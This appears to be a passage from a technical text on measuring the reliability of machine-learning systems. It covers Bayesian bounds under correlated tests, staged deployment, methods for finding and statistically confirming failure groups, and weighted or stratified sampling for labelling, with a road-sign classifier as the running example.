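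Salako and Muhammad's comparison with the uniform prior shows how much the result can depend on assuming a smooth curve. Under the uniform prior, Strigini and Littlewood's program with 4,602 failure-free tests had an 18% chance of failing in the next 1,000 demands. Salako and Muhammad keep only that prior's probabilities that the failure probability p is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The same assurance then takes 51,882 failure-free tests. If one test fails, it takes 9,681 tests in total with the full uniform prior and 56,634 with only the three probabilities.

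With only two intervals, any failure reduces the worst-case chance to zero. In the worst case, all the probability in the lower interval is at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and all the probability in the upper interval is arbitrarily close to p = 1, where the model would almost certainly fail again. An assessor who expects some failures therefore needs at least three intervals, which requires evidence that p is probably very small but not zero.

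### Doubts about independence

The calculations so far assume independent tests. Since a failure-free run can't supply the correlation that the design effect needs, a Bayesian assessor can put a prior on that as well. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has one extra parameter, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n successes is

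(1 − p) [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − p, however large n is. A model with p = 0.001 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests.

Salako and Zhao consider three assessors with different beta priors, all with a mean p of 0.0001, who each allow a 5% chance that results cluster and a 5% chance that they alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that p is at most 0.0001 rises and then falls towards zero for all three. Allowing for clustering causes the fall, while allowing for alternation has no noticeable effect.

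Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the result to assessors who can justify only θ and ε. Let δ be the probability that results cluster. If δ is at most 1 − θ and the assessor rules out alternation, the worst-case confidence after n failure-free tests is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)ⁿ + δ(1 − b)]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and a 1% doubt, confidence reaches 95% after about 1,010 tests instead of 830. It peaks at 98% after about 4,400 tests, drops below 95% after about 15,600, and is down to 38% after 50,000. With a 5% doubt, it peaks at 93%.

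More successes can reduce confidence because a long run without failures makes it more likely that the test inputs were all easy or that the oracle missed failures. A model with a p of 0.0001 would fail about five times in 50,000 independent tests, so a perfect run would be surprising even for a good model unless the testing was flawed in one of these ways. If the assessor could assign probability θ to p being exactly zero, confidence would level off at about 99% instead of collapsing. That assumption may be reasonable for a simple protection system, but Salako and Zhao do not expect it to hold for driving software that relies on machine learning.

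A few failures can even help, because a failure followed by a success proves that λ is not 1. Worst-case confidence can then approach certainty in a long enough test, provided that the assessor has a positive lower limit on p and a belief in clustering weaker than θ. After a long run without failures, further successes may not increase confidence, so the assessor should spend effort on checking the oracle and the choice of inputs.

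### Logs that omit the kind of failure

Operating records often show that a system failed without showing how. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study the effect of this omission, using the example of a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm, with unknown probability P, or by missing a danger, with unknown probability Q. They are interested in the total failure probability, P + Q. A detailed log gives the number of failures of each kind, while a coarse log gives only their sum.

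They prove four theorems, one for each combination of log and lower limit. The lower limit applies either to the total P + Q or to P and Q separately. In the numerical example, P and Q are each at least 10⁻¹⁵, and the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the total is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor requires 95% confidence after the test.

All four theorems require the same number of tests if no test fails, but very different numbers after one failure. Suppose the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes, and the assessor wants to recover 95% confidence in the bound that those successes supported.

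| Log | Lower limit | Further successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | on the total, or on each kind | about 10¹⁰ |
| Detailed | on each kind | about 10¹³ |
| Detailed | on the total only | no number is enough |

The result in the last row has the same cause as the loss of confidence without a lower limit. A limit on the total still allows P to be zero, with all of a good monitor's failure probability in Q. If the failure was a false alarm, a detailed log rules out P = 0, which eliminates all the probability that the worst prior assigned to good monitors. With a coarse log, the failure could have been of either kind, so P = 0 remains possible.

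Here a coarse log gives a more optimistic answer than a detailed one, even though it contains less information. The answer is a correct minimum confidence for an assessor who knows only the total, but the same assessor could be far less confident after reading the full record. To address this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible division of the failures and use the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. This method always gives zero if the lower limit applies only to the total.

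The size of the gap depends on the setting. Suppose the road-sign example has two kinds of misreading, each with a lower limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. After one failure, the assessor needs about 7,660 tests with a coarse log and about 9,270 with a detailed one. The thousandfold gap appears when the number of tests is far greater than 1/ε and the claimed bound is very close to the target. The complete loss of confidence in the last row of the table can occur at any scale.

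### Staged deployment

Developers often release a system on a small scale and expand its use as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence this practice can justify. They replace the claim about p with a more modest one, that the system will probably get through a limited period without a mishap, such as a serious accident. In the simplest version, the assessor has a prior confidence θ that p is exactly zero. After T demands without a mishap, the probability of surviving the next m is at least the minimum, over all values of q between 0 and 1, of

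[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(T + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^T]

This minimum depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to T. With θ = 0.9, the system has at least a 97% chance of running without a mishap for as long as it already has, and at least a 94% chance of doing so for five times as long. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the future period over which the required confidence holds. For 95% confidence, this horizon is five times as long as the past operation if θ is 0.92, equally long if θ is 0.82, and only a fifth as long if θ is 0.5. Staged deployment therefore still depends on a strong prior belief, which it can extend but not replace.

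If a fleet stays the same size and the horizon is five times its past operation, two months without a mishap cover the next ten. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and a horizon of k times the past operation lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. With k = 5, a year without a mishap covers about another year and a half. If the company doubles production after five years, the horizon at that moment drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

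Bishop and colleagues regard a p of zero as plausible only for very simple systems, such as a well-verified safety monitor for vehicles in a mine or factory. For complex systems, they instead use a prior confidence that p is below some small ε, which works while (1 − ε)ᵐ stays close to 1. If the road-sign classifier's p equalled an ε of 0.0001, it would have a 95% chance of classifying 500 signs without an error, which is about eight hours of driving at one sign a minute. Developers could lower ε by continuing to verify and simulate the system during deployment, but Bishop and colleagues leave open how far. The model must also stay the same, or the developers must show that each update does no harm.

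A single accident destroys the confidence built up in this way. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming if the target were one per 100 million kilometres. The method becomes unsuitable as use grows, because even an acceptable system will eventually have an accident. If p is exactly one in 100 million per kilometre, the chance of at least one accident is about 10% after 10 million kilometres and 50% after 70 million.

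## How failures gather on rare inputs and how the groups are found

Failures often come from a small part of the operational profile, but a failure probability does not show which inputs cause them. In the road-sign example, temporary signs partly covered by snow make up 0.1% of demands but 22% of failures.

| Type of input | Share of demands | Share of failures | Failures expected in 2,995 random tests |
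|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in daylight | 95% | 51.6% | 2.8 |
| Signs in night rain | 4.9% | 26.6% | 1.5 |
| Temporary signs partly covered by snow | 0.1% | 21.7% | 1.2 |

A random test of 1,000 signs has a 37% chance of containing no snowy signs, and a 67% chance of containing no snowy signs that the classifier gets wrong. The confidence bound from such a test is still valid, because random sampling picks snowy signs as often as the car meets them. But a tester who doesn't know that snow is the problem can't repair the classifier or warn its users.

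A failure group is a set of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model fails more often than average. Much of the literature calls it an error slice.

### Hidden subgroups and their causes

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the first clear demonstration in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually different kinds of case. A network can do well on the label overall but badly on one kind, and nobody will notice if the dataset does not record the kinds. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

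One network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the cervical ones, which occur in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 that the network missed. Another network, which looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, was scored by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It scored 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network had probably learned in part to recognise the treatment. It did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. This was hard to see in the overall score of 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain.

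Models do not always fail on rare subgroups, however. In a set of limb X-rays, images showing metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network scored 0.98 on them. It scored 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43% of the abnormal cases but is hard to see. The dataset's labels also identified only 60% of the cases of that disease.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, distinguish two main causes of such gaps. One is inherent difficulty. Some subgroups look so much like another class that every model will make mistakes on them. For example, no classifier can read a speed-limit sign if snow hides the digits. The other cause is imbalance in the training data. Training normally minimises the average error, so a subgroup with few examples has little influence on the result. Sohoni and colleagues construct a case with two classes,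 each made up of a common and a rare subgroup. As the share α of the rare subgroups approaches zero, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on the worst subgroup falls at least in proportion to α. A model trained to minimise the worst subgroup's error comes close to perfect accuracy on the same data. This kind of training requires knowing the subgroups, and it can correct for imbalance but not for inherent difficulty, which needs a better camera or a different sensor.

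A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and its last layer applies a fixed rule to them. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of features, the network would fail equally often on both. When it fails much more often on one, the features must separate the two at least partly, which is why a tester can hope to find unknown subgroups.

### Input types that the test never contained

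No search can find a group whose inputs are missing from the data. The tester can, however, estimate how common such inputs are with a formula that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the tester sorts n random inputs into types and finds that N₁ of the types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the total share of demands that belong to unseen types is

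N₁ / n

To see why, let aᵢ be the share of demands that belong to type i. The test misses this type with probability (1 − aᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected share of demands that belong to unseen types is Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)ⁿ. The test contains the type exactly once with probability n aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of N₁/n is Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same sum.

Suppose a tester describes each of 3,000 random road signs by its class, the weather, the light and anything that covers it. Sixty combinations occur once and 20 occur twice. About 60/3,000, or 2%, of future signs will show a combination missing from the test. The standard error of this estimate is approximately √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of combinations that occur once and twice, and n is the number of signs tested. Here it is 0.3 percentage points.

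The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much unseen types add to the failure probability. The tester uses types that occur once as a proxy for types that do not occur at all, counting the failures among the 60 signs whose type occurs once and dividing by 3,000. Three failures would give 0.001, more than half the classifier's failure probability of 0.00184. An estimate from three failures is very imprecise, but it shows whether unseen types could matter.

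The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the inputs. If every image counts as its own type, N₁ equals n and the estimate is 100%. With only the three types of the road-sign example, a test that contained no snowy signs would give an estimate of zero. The formula works best with many rare types, and it does not account for types that first appear after the test, such as a new sign design.

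### Clustering the failed inputs

The simplest way to find failure groups is to collect the failed inputs and sort them by appearance. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called SAFE, which needs only the failed images and no access to the network's internals.

1. A separate network, trained on general photographs, converts each failed image into 512 features.
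2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, reduces these to 256.
3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN joins images that lie close together. An image with at least a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance becomes the core of a cluster, and images near a core join it. The rest count as noise.
4. An engineer looks at about five images from each cluster and decides what they have in common.

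Attaoui and colleagues tested SAFE on six networks, including a traffic-sign classifier that misread roughly 2,400 of 12,631 test images. Over ten training runs, SAFE sorted the misread signs into 7 to 12 clusters, so an engineer needed to inspect only about 2% of them. For a network that classifies the position of a driver's head, one cluster contained heads turned so far that one eye was hidden.

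Clustering can discard rare failures as noise. In an eye-tracking example, ten failed images showed the eye in an unusual position. They form a cluster if the minimum number of neighbours is set to ten or less, but are treated as noise if it is higher. Collecting ten failures on snowy road signs would take about 25,000 random tests.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, created failures with known causes to measure what clustering misses. They took images that six networks had classified correctly and added blur, darkness, face masks and other disturbances until the networks failed. They then compared 99 combinations of feature extraction and clustering, and counted a cause as found if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. The combination they recommend found 28 of 29 causes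 but produced 174 clusters, about six per cause. A version with k-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, found 20 causes and produced 24 clusters.

These results depend heavily on how common a cause is among the failures. The recommended combination found causes 100% of the time when they accounted for at least 18% of the failed images, and 85% of the time when they were rarer. The k-means version dropped from 87% to 46%. No combination did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures. Snowy signs are 22% of the road-sign classifier's failures, so they would count as a common cause if the tester had collected enough failures. Artificial blur and darkness change the whole image, so real causes may be harder to separate.

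A cluster of failures is not yet a failure group, because it has no failure rate. More than half of the road-sign failures happen in daylight. Clustering would therefore return some tidy clusters of daylight signs, although the classifier fails less often on those than on average. To get a failure rate, the tester must also find out how common the shared feature is among all inputs:

failure probability in the group = p × (share of failures) / (share of demands)

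For snowy signs this gives 0.00184 × 0.217 / 0.001, or 0.4. For daylight signs it gives 0.001.

Another option is to cluster correct and failed inputs together. Sohoni and colleagues do this within each class, using the features of the network under test. They found that k-means and similar algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so their method, GEORGE, divides the data into more clusters than seem necessary and keeps the small ones that are distinct from the rest. On four image tasks, performance on the worst cluster estimated performance on the worst true subgroup with, on average, less than half the error of overall performance.

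Simple clustering can find some of these groups but miss others. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in a cluster with many failures showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. On the limb X-rays, the corresponding shares for metal hardware were 29% and 26%, a difference too small to help an engineer find the group.

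### Searching for compact regions of failure

Clustering sorts inputs by similarity and leaves the failure rate for later. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for both at once. Their method, MCSD, needs a set of inputs with right answers, the model's loss on each (a number that is high when the model is badly wrong) and a general-purpose network to extract features. It links every input to its k nearest neighbours in the feature space and gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the weights that maximise

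Σ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ, subject to Σ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here lᵢ is the loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the weights of inputs on which the model does badly, and the second raises the weights of inputs that are neighbours of each other. The tester sets λ, which balances the two terms, and α, the largest share of the data that the group may contain. The inputs with the highest weights form the group. The tester then removes them and repeats the search to find the next group.

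Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, a collection of 886 tasks with known failure groups. The usual score, precision at 10, is the share of the ten top-ranked inputs that belong to the known group.

| Kind of known group | MCSD | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 61% | 53% |
| Misleading correlation in the training data | 47% | 36% |
| Wrong labels | 61% | 52% |

Domino is an older method that clusters inputs in a feature space shared by images and text. MCSD was better than Domino on all three kinds of group, but about four or five of its ten best candidates were still wrong. Yu and colleagues also report that MCSD's groups are more compact than those of other methods, but this is weaker evidence because MCSD maximises compactness directly.

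MCSD also found plausible groups in ordinary datasets. For a network that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, MCSD returned images taken at night. The network's average precision, a combined score for finding objects without false alarms, was 54% on these images and 71% overall.

The main limitation is the fixed group size. If only 0.1% of all road signs are snowy and the tester sets α to 1%, even a perfect search can't return a group in which more than a tenth of the signs are snowy. The search also returns a group whether or not the model has a systematic weakness, and a person still has to work out what the signs in the group share.

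### Naming features and then checking them

Newer methods start with features people can understand, then look for the ones associated with failures. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as the object's colour or the amount of clutter. The model then gives every image a value for each attribute. HiBug2 searches combinations of these values, starting with single values and adding one attribute at a time. It drops any combination with fewer than ten images, along with every narrower version of it. It reports groups whose average performance is more than 0.2 below the overall performance.

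HiBug2 reported 1,086 failure groups for one image classifier tested on five kinds of bear and 384 for another. For networks that detect cars and pedestrians, it reported between 2,014 and 4,808. Many of these groups overlap, since a weakness on dark images can reappear as dark images with clutter and dark images with a small object. The groups can still help in choosing training data. When Chen and colleagues retrained the bear classifier with 500 extra images from its worst groups, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data.

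Chen and colleagues argue that occasional mistakes by the labelling model hardly change a group's average, which is true of large groups but not of rare ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 signs are snowy, and the model marks all of them as snowy but also marks 1% of the others. The "snowy" group then has 1,099 signs, and its failure rate is 3.8% instead of 40%. The tester would still notice the group, but would underestimate its failure probability by a factor of about ten.

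*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes its explanations from the network under test, which is a concept bottleneck model. This kind of model first predicts concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background" and then chooses the class from these predictions alone. For each concept, CB-SLICE calculates how much the class prediction would change if the concept were switched on or off. It keeps the most influential concepts, clusters the failed inputs by the network's scores for those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that best define it.

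In one experiment, a network had to add two handwritten digits. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, and CB-SLICE, a method for finding failure groups, found the pairs of ones that were not red. The network had read both digits correctly but given the wrong sum, because it had rarely seen that combination in training. In another group, it misread a 3 as a 2. An engineer would fix the wrong sums by adding more examples of the rare pair, and the misreadings by adding more varied 3s. Across four datasets, the method's precision at 10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. But it works only with concept bottleneck models, and it can't name a concept, such as snow, unless the training images are labelled with it.

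Attributes also miss relations between objects, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each candidate group in a sentence. A language model proposes the sentences from its general knowledge and from descriptions of sample images. A second model, which takes both images and text, scores how well the sentence fits each object, with a score c between 0 and 1. To test whether the failure rate rises with c, GH-ESD takes only objects with c above 0.5, fits a straight line within each of many overlapping windows, and keeps the sentence if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

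This check accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected very distant cars, because failures did not rise steadily with the score, and was inconclusive for cars hidden by trees, because there were too few examples. However, taking the steepest of many slopes makes it easier for a sentence to pass by chance, especially since a window may contain only five objects.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for the method from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 failure groups, 21 of them for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching failures to them. On the detection groups, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD produced 102 groups and HiBug2 produced 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's groups and 36% of HiBug2's were related to one of the researchers' groups. Zhang and colleagues replaced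 every failure outside the defined groups with the correct answer, which makes the benchmark easier than real data in one respect, since unrelated failures could not interfere with the search.

Hospital images often lack records of age, sex or equipment. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train networks to infer such attributes from the image, and use a small set with complete records to correct the inferred probabilities. Their method compares the values of one attribute at a time, rather than trying every combination as HiBug2 does, because the combined groups would soon become too small to measure. It also leaves out values with too few examples. When they gave the inferred groups to five training methods on three medical datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of 15 cases, but average accuracy across the classes fell in four of them.

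### Why benchmark results disagree

The same method can score very differently in two comparisons. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background misleads bird classifiers, Zhang and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare. The official validation set does not have this imbalance. If so, Domino's higher score depended on having many examples of the group it had to find, which a tester in practice would not have.

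The usual score also leaves out false alarms. For each known group, Konforti and colleagues take the discovered group that matches it best and ignore the rest. A method that returns thousands of groups has thousands of chances to match, and meaningless groups don't lower its score. A high precision at 10 therefore indicates that a known weakness is somewhere on the list, but it isn't evidence that any particular entry is a real weakness.

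### Confirming a group

A newly found group's failure rate usually looks higher than it really is, because testers single the group out for its failures. Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 difficult road-sign images into 200 groups of 50, and the network has the same 10% failure probability in every group. There is an 85% chance that at least one group will contain 11 or more failures, a failure rate of at least 22%. On new images from that group, the network would fail about 10% of the time.

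The remedy is to keep some data out of the search. The tester writes down the definition of the group, applies it to the held-out inputs without looking at the model's results, and only then counts the failures. The exact binomial bound is valid for this count if the inputs are independent. The definition has to work for inputs the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong, so "the images in cluster 7" is not enough. On dcbench, Yu and colleagues search one dataset and score the groups on another. HiBug2 takes its long lists from the data it searched, so their entries are only candidates.

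Some of those candidates could be accidents, especially the small ones. If a classifier has 78% accuracy and its failures are spread evenly, a group of ten images has a 4.8% chance of showing an accuracy more than 20 percentage points below the average. A search through 10,000 such groups would therefore report about 480 by chance. For groups of 50 images, the chance falls to 0.04%, and the same search would report about four.

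Held-out data reduce this problem, but it remains if the tester checks many groups. For each group, the tester can calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as many failures if the group had only the average failure probability, and compare it with the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of groups, as for repeated attempts at a test. With 100 groups, this Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0005 to conclude that a group fails more often than average.

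The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false groups among those accepted to 5%, rather than limiting the chance of accepting any false group. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k groups. Suppose the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0040, and all the others are above 0.05. The fourth is the last p-value within its limit, which is 0.0020, so the procedure accepts four groups, while Bonferroni would accept only one. The 5% limit holds if the groups are independent or tend to fail together. For other kinds of dependence, a stricter version divides the limits on the p-values by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for 100 groups.

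Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of GH-ESD that uses rank correlations and p-values, and report that its results remained stable under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A tester can reduce the correction needed by choosing a few promising groups during the search and checking only those on the held-out data.

The number of examples needed depends on how much worse the group is than average. For each road-sign group, the table gives about how many signs from the group are needed for an 80% chance of confirming that it fails more often than the overall probability of 0.00184. The last column gives the number of random signs that would contain that many from the group on average.

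| Group | Failure probability | Signs needed if it is the only group checked | Signs needed with a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups | Random signs to collect for the corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 0.01 | 430 | 1,140 | 23,000 |
| Snow | 0.4 | 4 | 7 | 7,000 |

The snowy signs are much rarer but easier to confirm as a failure group, because two failures among seven signs would be extremely unlikely at the average failure rate. Confirming that a group is bad is much easier than measuring how bad it is. If three of seven snowy signs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the group's failure probability runs from 0.10 to 0.82. Narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side would take about 92 snowy signs. The tester would need about 92,000 random signs to find that many, unless they deliberately collected snowy ones.

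### Catalogues of language-model failures

The same kinds of search work on text. Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to BERT, a small language model, which they had trained to recognise toxic comments. It recognised 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% of those in the group that MCSD found. To describe the group, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten of its comments and ten other toxic comments and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT answered that the group's comments criticised conservatism and defended marginalised people. The researchers then read the comments and agreed that most of them expressed a positive attitude towards minorities. The low accuracy was measured, but the description depends on one model's comparison of a small sample.

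Developers of larger language models often sort wrong answers into categories, sometimes with another language model as the labeller. A few broad categories can easily cover most failures, but they may be too vague to show developers what to repair first. Zhang and colleagues place all 42 of their failure groups under three headings: semantic confusion, contextual interference and intrinsic visual difficulty. An engineer could not learn from the heading "semantic confusion" that the detector mistakes dumpsters for trucks.

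Narrower categories are more useful but less stable. Several results for image models show what they depend on.

- The task and the model: Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the groups found for different models. On average, the lists for four object detectors had 86% of their groups in common, while those for three image classifiers shared only 31%. They suggest that detectors fail on images that are hard for any model, while classifiers fail according to their training data.
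- The source of the categories: in GH-ESD, sentences from the language model's general knowledge alone gave a precision at 10 of 0.62, and sentences from the dataset alone gave 0.21. Together they gave 0.73, and only 14% of the patterns came from both sources.
- The labeller: Konforti and colleagues asked two other methods to explain why a network had misclassified some photographs of women. One gave the keyword "native" and the other "man". Neither keyword came from the network's own reasoning.

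A catalogue of language-model failures is likely to have the same weaknesses, because its categories also depend on the questions asked, the model tested and the labeller. Rare categories are the least reliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 wrong answers belong to a category, and the labeller finds nine of them but wrongly adds 2% of the other 990. The catalogue will list about 29 answers in the category, nearly three times the true number, and about two thirds of them will not belong there. Developers can detect this by having a second labeller sort the same answers, and by testing the model on new prompts written to fit the category.

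## Choosing which inputs to label

Testers often have far more inputs than they can label. A fleet of cars might record a million road signs, but a person has to check what each sign shows. Labeling a random sample gives a valid estimate of the failure probability p, but most of the labels go to inputs that the model handles correctly. In the road-sign example, 3,000 random labels would reveal only five or six failures.

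Labeling only the suspicious inputs can greatly overstate the failure rate. If the pool of a million signs matches the operational profile exactly, the classifier misreads 1,840 of them, 950 in daylight, 490 in night rain and 400 in snow. If the tester labels all 1,000 snowy signs and 2,000 of those in night rain, about 420 of the 3,000 will be failures, a rate of 14%, or 76 times the true p. This estimate cannot be corrected later, because the daylight signs, which account for more than half of the failures, had no chance of being selected.

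### Weighting each result by its selection probability

The bias disappears if every input has some chance of selection and the tester corrects for the size of that chance. Let N be the number of inputs in the pool, and let zᵢ be 1 if the model fails on input i and 0 otherwise. The tester makes n draws, and each draw selects input i with probability qᵢ. The weighted estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ / (N qᵢ), summed over the inputs drawn

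A failure on an input with twice the average selection probability therefore counts half as much. The expected value of each term is Σ qᵢ zᵢ / (N qᵢ) over the whole pool, and since qᵢ cancels, this equals the pool's failure rate whatever probabilities the tester chose. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ zᵢ / qᵢ − p² ], summed over the whole pool

When all inputs have the same selection probability, qᵢ = 1/N, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, as in ordinary random sampling. To reduce it, the tester must give higher selection probabilities to the inputs on which the model fails. Testers use the same kind of weighting with simulators and when the operational profile changes.

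The tester cannot know in advance which inputs will fail, but may have an estimate fᵢ of the failure probability on each input. The expected variance is then lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of fᵢ. A selection rule that finds more failures does not necessarily give a more precise estimate of p. Suppose the tester knows the exact failure probability of each of the three types of road sign and selects signs in proportion to it. About 270 of 3,000 labels will then reveal failures, roughly fifty times as many as with random sampling, but the estimate of p is no more precise because fᵢ cancels out of the variance and leaves p(1 − p)/n. Selecting in proportion to the square root of fᵢ reveals only about 28 failures but lowers the variance by 31%.

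### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of random inputs from each. The groups can come from a search for failure groups or from simple records, such as the weather. If group h has a share W_h of the demands, a failure probability p_h and n_h labels, the estimate of p is Σ W_h p̂_h, where p̂_h is the observed failure rate in the group. Its variance is

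Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h, where σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h)

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to W_h σ_h. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives more labels to common groups and to groups whose results are hard to predict.

| Type of input | Share of demands W | Standard deviation σ | W × σ | Share of labels | Labels out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
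| Signs in daylight | 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.0300 | 85% | 2,545 |
| Signs in night rain | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.0049 | 14% | 413 |
| Temporary signs partly covered by snow | 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.0005 | 1.4% | 42 |

The variance of the estimate is now 0.00125/n, which is 32% lower than the 0.00184/n for random sampling, so about 2,050 labels give the same precision as 3,000 randomly sampled ones. Giving each group labels in proportion to its share of demands would reduce the variance by only 9%.

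The gain is modest because most of the variance comes from failures scattered among the common inputs. Daylight signs account for 85% of the remaining variance. Each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and knowing that a sign is in daylight doesn't help predict which ones will fail. Even if the tester already knew the exact failure probabilities in night rain and snow, and used every label on daylight signs, the variance would still be about half that of random sampling. A larger gain requires information that distinguishes the daylight signs the classifier misreads from those it reads correctly.

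A poor allocation can be worse than random sampling. If the tester gave each group 1,000 labels, the variance would be 51% higher, because too few labels would go to daylight signs. The tester doesn't know σ_h before the test and has to estimate it from a pilot sample or a second model, so the full 32% is a best case.

Neyman allocation also does not help a tester who expects no failures and wants an upper bound on the failure rate. With 3,000 random labels and no failures, the 95% bound is 0.0010. With the allocation in the table, the worst case consistent with a clean result is that all the failures lie in daylight, which had only 2,545 tests. The bound is then 0.95 × 0.00118, or about 0.0011.

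### DeepEST and DeepSample

Sampling methods for neural networks have often aimed to use the same labels to estimate accuracy and find failures. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents one such method, an adaptive one called DeepEST. After a random first draw, DeepEST makes another purely random draw 20% of the time. Otherwise, it uses the inputs already selected and a suspicion score to favour inputs in likely clusters of failures. The score can be the network's confidence (the probability it gives to its chosen class) or a measure of how unusual the input is compared with the training data. The accuracy estimate corrects for the unequal selection probabilities.

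Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of networks and image datasets, labeling 200 of 10,000 images each time. On LeNet5, a network that classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST, the version that uses confidence found an average of 65 of the 132 failures, while random sampling found about three. But in all five experiments, this version estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling, with a mean squared error 1.2 to 7 times as large. A version that combines confidence with distance from the training data found two to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Its mean squared error was smaller than random sampling's in three experiments, in one case by a factor of 17, and larger in the other two. These ratios are rough because each experiment was repeated only 30 times.

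The same researchers later compared eight sampling techniques, including DeepEST and random sampling, in *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024). They tested the techniques on nine image classifiers with accuracies from 57% to 95% and two networks that predict steering angles, with budgets of 50 to 800 labels. One technique sorted the inputs into ten groups by a suspicion score and applied Neyman allocation, with the spread of the scores in place of the unknown σ_h. It was among the three most accurate techniques in 22 of 24 summary comparisons, but random sampling was also in the top three in 12. The researchers concluded that all but two of the techniques estimated accuracy about equally well, and that the other two, one of which was DeepEST, did worse.

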